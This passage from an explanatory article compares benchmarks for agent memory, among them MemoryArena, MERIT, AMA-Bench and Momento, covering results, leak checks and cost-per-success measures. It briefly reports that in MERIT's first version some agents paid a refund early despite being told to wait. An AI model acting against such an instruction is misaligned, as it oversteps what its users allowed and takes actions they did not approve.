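| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| Average | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.261 |

On average, Mem0 added about half a correct purchase per task. Most of the gain came from GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not improve. Neither Mem0 nor Hindsight reliably changed the result of the first purchase, which is a useful check because there is nothing to remember at that point. No system completed more than 1.4% of the tasks in a single run.

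Acontext retrieved the most records per task, but the model used only an estimated 15% of them, compared with 84% of those retrieved by Mem0. The software calculated these rough estimates largely from overlapping words.

In this study, the model wrote one answer for each purchase instead of browsing the shop, so the study isn't a rerun of MemoryArena. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer, and 0.6 or more counted as correct. The memory systems could return at most three records at a time, although the sixth purchase may depend on any of the previous five. The study shows that some memory was better than none for two of the models, but without a full-context baseline it doesn't show that a memory system was better than keeping the history in the prompt.

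### Search, travel and formal reasoning

Memory systems did much better in MemoryArena's 221 search tasks, in which the agent looks for a person or thing that meets a growing list of conditions. An agent using GPT-5-mini found the right answer 6% of the time when given the full history, 24% with Mem0 and 28% with keyword search. These histories average 122,000 tokens, about three times as long as the shopping ones, and the model seems to lose track of information in them.

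The last prompt in each search task repeats the entire question, so an agent could ignore its memory and search for the answer from scratch. He et al. removed the questions that a model with search tools could answer in one attempt. The remaining questions are hard for that model, but a stronger one might answer them without memory.

Some of the intermediate questions are also too vague. In one task, the agent must first identify a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones, a description that fits millions of people. The agent answered "Barack Obama", kept that answer through the later steps, and gave it with 95% confidence as its final answer to a question about the author of a scientific paper.

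In the travel tasks, up to nine people join a trip one after another, and each has wishes that refer to other travellers' plans. For example, one traveller wants a breakfast that costs within 10% of Rebecca's $48 lunch. Every agent had a success rate of zero, so the researchers added a partial-credit score based on the share of each traveller's wishes that the plan meets. The full-context agent scored 0.52 and Mem0 scored 0.24.

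The agent met a wish less often when it depended on more earlier decisions. With the full history in the prompt, the agent met 48% of wishes that depended on no other traveller's plan and 15% of those at the end of a chain of four. The information was always available, so the decline must come from the agent struggling to find it and reason with it. A memory system with perfect recall could still have a success rate of zero here.

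In the mathematics and physics tasks, the agent works through a research paper's argument one result at a time. These tasks come closest to testing a reusable skill, but there are only 40 in mathematics and 20 in physics. With GPT-5-mini, GraphRAG scores 60% in physics and the full history scores 50%, a difference of two problems.

In the published reviews of He and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that nothing in MemoryArena's world changes between sessions, so the agent never has to tell current information from outdated information. The researchers replied that they designed the tasks so that past information stays relevant. An agent that did well on them could still mishandle information that changes, such as an address.

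### Planted facts and leak checks

*When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a benchmark with simpler tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. It groups episodes into series of four to six that concern the same people, orders or computer systems. A series can contain four kinds of episode:

1. In a planting episode, the user mentions a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet.
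2. In an update episode, the user changes the fact.
3. In a probe episode, the agent needs the fact to complete a task, but the user doesn't repeat it.
4. In an independent episode, the agent can complete the task without remembering anything.

Before the test, the software checks that the planted value isn't in the probe's instructions or in the database the agent can query. Each value is also unique within its series, so the agent can't get it from another task.

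In the first version, some agents paid the refund during the planting episode, despite the instruction to wait. The refund was already in the database when the probe began, so the scoring program counted the task as complete. MERIT now counts a probe as a success only if the required change happens during that episode. In the pilot, 22 probes began with the change already made, and it scored all of them as failures.

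In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of the dependent tasks in any domain or at any difficulty level. They completed 83% to 100% of the independent tasks, so they could use the tools. Agents with memory completed 55% to 100% of the easiest dependent tasks.

The no-memory run is needed alongside the leak check because a text search can find the number 37.50 in a database but can't show whether a model would guess that the shop usually refunds half the price.

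### When the fact changes

MERIT's hardest tasks require a fact that the user has since changed. The table gives success rates on these tasks for three kinds of memory. Each cell lists the figures for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over past episodes | 90%, 95%, 30% | 70%, 45%, 60% | 70%, 38%, 37% |
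| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 100% | 98%, 80%, 100% |
| List of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 100%, 100%, 70% | 100%, 100%, 90% | 93%, 90%, 90% |

Similarity search returns the old and new values together, with nothing to show which is newer. A rewritten summary or an updated list usually contains only the latest value. In all three domains of the pilot, combining the list with similarity search did worse than using the list alone, because the search brought back the old values.

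Similarity search was also the least predictable. With it, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time on the same customer support tasks in three runs that differed only in random seed. Each result covers about 20 dependent tasks, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a system performs.

The researchers tested only one version of each kind of memory, and the version can matter more than the kind. Success on updated facts in the three domains was 0%, 15% and 0% when summaries were made by cutting off old text, and 100%, 70% and 100% when a language model wrote them. Similarity search might also do much better if each record had a date, which the researchers suggest but didn't test.

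### Correct values that agents didn't use

MERIT also checks whether the agent acted on what it retrieved. Among dependent episodes where the right value was in the prompt, its ignore rate is the share where that value was missing from the agent's commands. In the pilot's updated-fact tasks, similarity search retrieved the right value 55 times and the agent used it 30 times, so the ignore rate was 25/55, or 45%, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 58%.

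"Ignore" is slightly misleading here, because the old value was often in the prompt too, and the agent may have read both and chosen the wrong one. The program that looks for the value in the agent's commands can also miss it if the agent writes it in another format. A person checked 100 episodes and agreed with the program on all but seven, in which the agent had used the value and the program had missed it. The true ignore rate is therefore probably somewhat lower.

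An agent can also have a good reason not to act. With the full history in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the updated customer support tasks, while the three models in the table completed all of them. In the failures, it quoted the right refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the new amount was what the customer had said. Many companies would want an agent to do this. The researchers therefore recommend comparing each model's memory results with its own full-context result to reveal such caution.

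### What each extra success costs

To compare costs, MERIT divides the gain in success rate by the extra cost per episode, including the cost of writing memories. If *S* is the success rate on dependent tasks and *C* is the cost per episode, then

$$\text{benefit per dollar} = \frac{S_{\text{memory}} - S_{\text{none}}}{C_{\text{memory}} - C_{\text{none}}}$$

On the easiest customer support tasks, the list of facts raised the success rate from 0% to 100% and the cost from $0.00046 to $0.00066, or about 4,800 extra successes per extra dollar. In IT operations, similarity search was the best value, at about 6,600 extra successes per extra dollar. Putting the full history in the prompt was never the best value, at 1,200 to 1,700.

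This measure can mislead when the cost difference is small. In an early version, the list of facts used fixed text patterns instead of a language model, and in IT operations the agent with memory cost less than the one without. This made the ratio negative, even though the memory was both cheaper and better. The formula also treats every failure alike, so refunding the wrong amount counts the same as asking the customer to confirm it. At these prices, one wrong refund would cost far more than any difference in cost between the memory systems.

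### AMA-Bench and Momento

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2026) tests memory by asking questions about records of an agent's work, such as what had to be true before a certain action could succeed. People wrote 2,496 of the questions, including 360 about ALFWorld episodes, and software generated another 1,200. With Qwen3-32B, the full-context baseline answered 51.8% of the human-written questions correctly, compared with 46.1% for the best existing memory system, 21.0% for Mem0 and 57.2% for the researchers' own system. The baseline did this well even though the model could read only about 32,000 tokens and the software cut the middle out of longer records.

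A further test measured how much information four memory systems lost in storage and how much in search. In a simple simulated world, the model answered 46% of questions correctly when given only the steps that contained the evidence. It answered 27% to 37% correctly when given each system's stored version of those steps, and 20% to 26% when the system also had to find them.

Testing an agent with questions takes fewer resources than having it complete tasks, but the answers may not predict task success. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues compared the two measures for six memory systems and found correlations of 0.96 in a text game and 0.98 on database tasks. The text-game correlation mostly reflects the gap between two good systems and four weak ones. The weak ones differed by only about two points on the questions but by ten points in task success. AMA-Bench also covers memory only within an episode,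 so it complements tests like MERIT but can't replace them.

*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 161 service tasks that depend on earlier sessions, then checks the final database, the reply and the tools the agent used. The best model, Gemma4-31B, completed 78.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 47.8% in all three. Agents most often failed by leaving out a tool call, usually one that would have checked information. For example, they relied on what an old session suggested about a user's membership instead of looking up its current benefits.

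Unlike MemoryArena, Momento tests whether the agent checks old information before relying on it. However, its users are simulated, and an agent can fail for skipping an expected tool call even if it leaves the database correct. Its main results also compare models rather than memory systems, so they don't show how much memory contributed.

### Adding dependent tasks to the four families

An evaluator can build similar tasks in the standard environments. The table gives an example for each.

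| Family | Earlier session | Later task | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The user says which of three mugs is for guests | Put the guest mug in the coffee machine | 1 in 3 |
| ScienceWorld | The agent finds out whether unknown substance B conducts electricity | Put the same substance in the right box, with no battery or wires available | 1 in 2 |
| WebShop | The user keeps one of four shoe sizes and returns the rest | Buy another pair in the size that fitted | 1 in 4 |
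| LoCoMo | Caroline mentions that her dog can't eat chicken | Choose the only one of five dog foods without chicken | 1 in 5 |

The evaluator would have to modify the software to keep the mug's role and the substance's properties the same between sessions. The later task also mustn't give the answer away. If the dog food task mentions an allergy, for instance, the model might guess that chicken is the problem.

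Because the agent can guess, an agent without memory won't score zero on these tasks. If *g* is the chance of guessing right and *s* is the success rate, then

$$\text{success above chance} = \frac{s-g}{1-g}$$

On the ScienceWorld task, a success rate of 75% is only halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

A short pilot can show whether the tasks work. The agent without memory should score close to the guessing rate. If it does better, it can find the answer without remembering it. The same agent with the correct fact written in its prompt should complete nearly every task. If it doesn't, the rest of the task is too hard, and even a good memory system could score poorly. MERIT's updated-fact tasks pass both checks with the three models in its main test, whereas MemoryArena's shopping tasks fail the second.

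Tasks that cannot be solved without memory can still be too easy as tests of it. MERIT's users state each fact clearly, and a series has at most six episodes. On the easiest customer support tasks, an agent with the full history used only about 2,900 tokens per episode, so a memory system had little to search through. In a more realistic version, the user would mention the fact in passing, and dozens of unrelated sessions would follow before the agent needed it. The evaluator can vary the number of sessions to find out when each memory system begins to fail.
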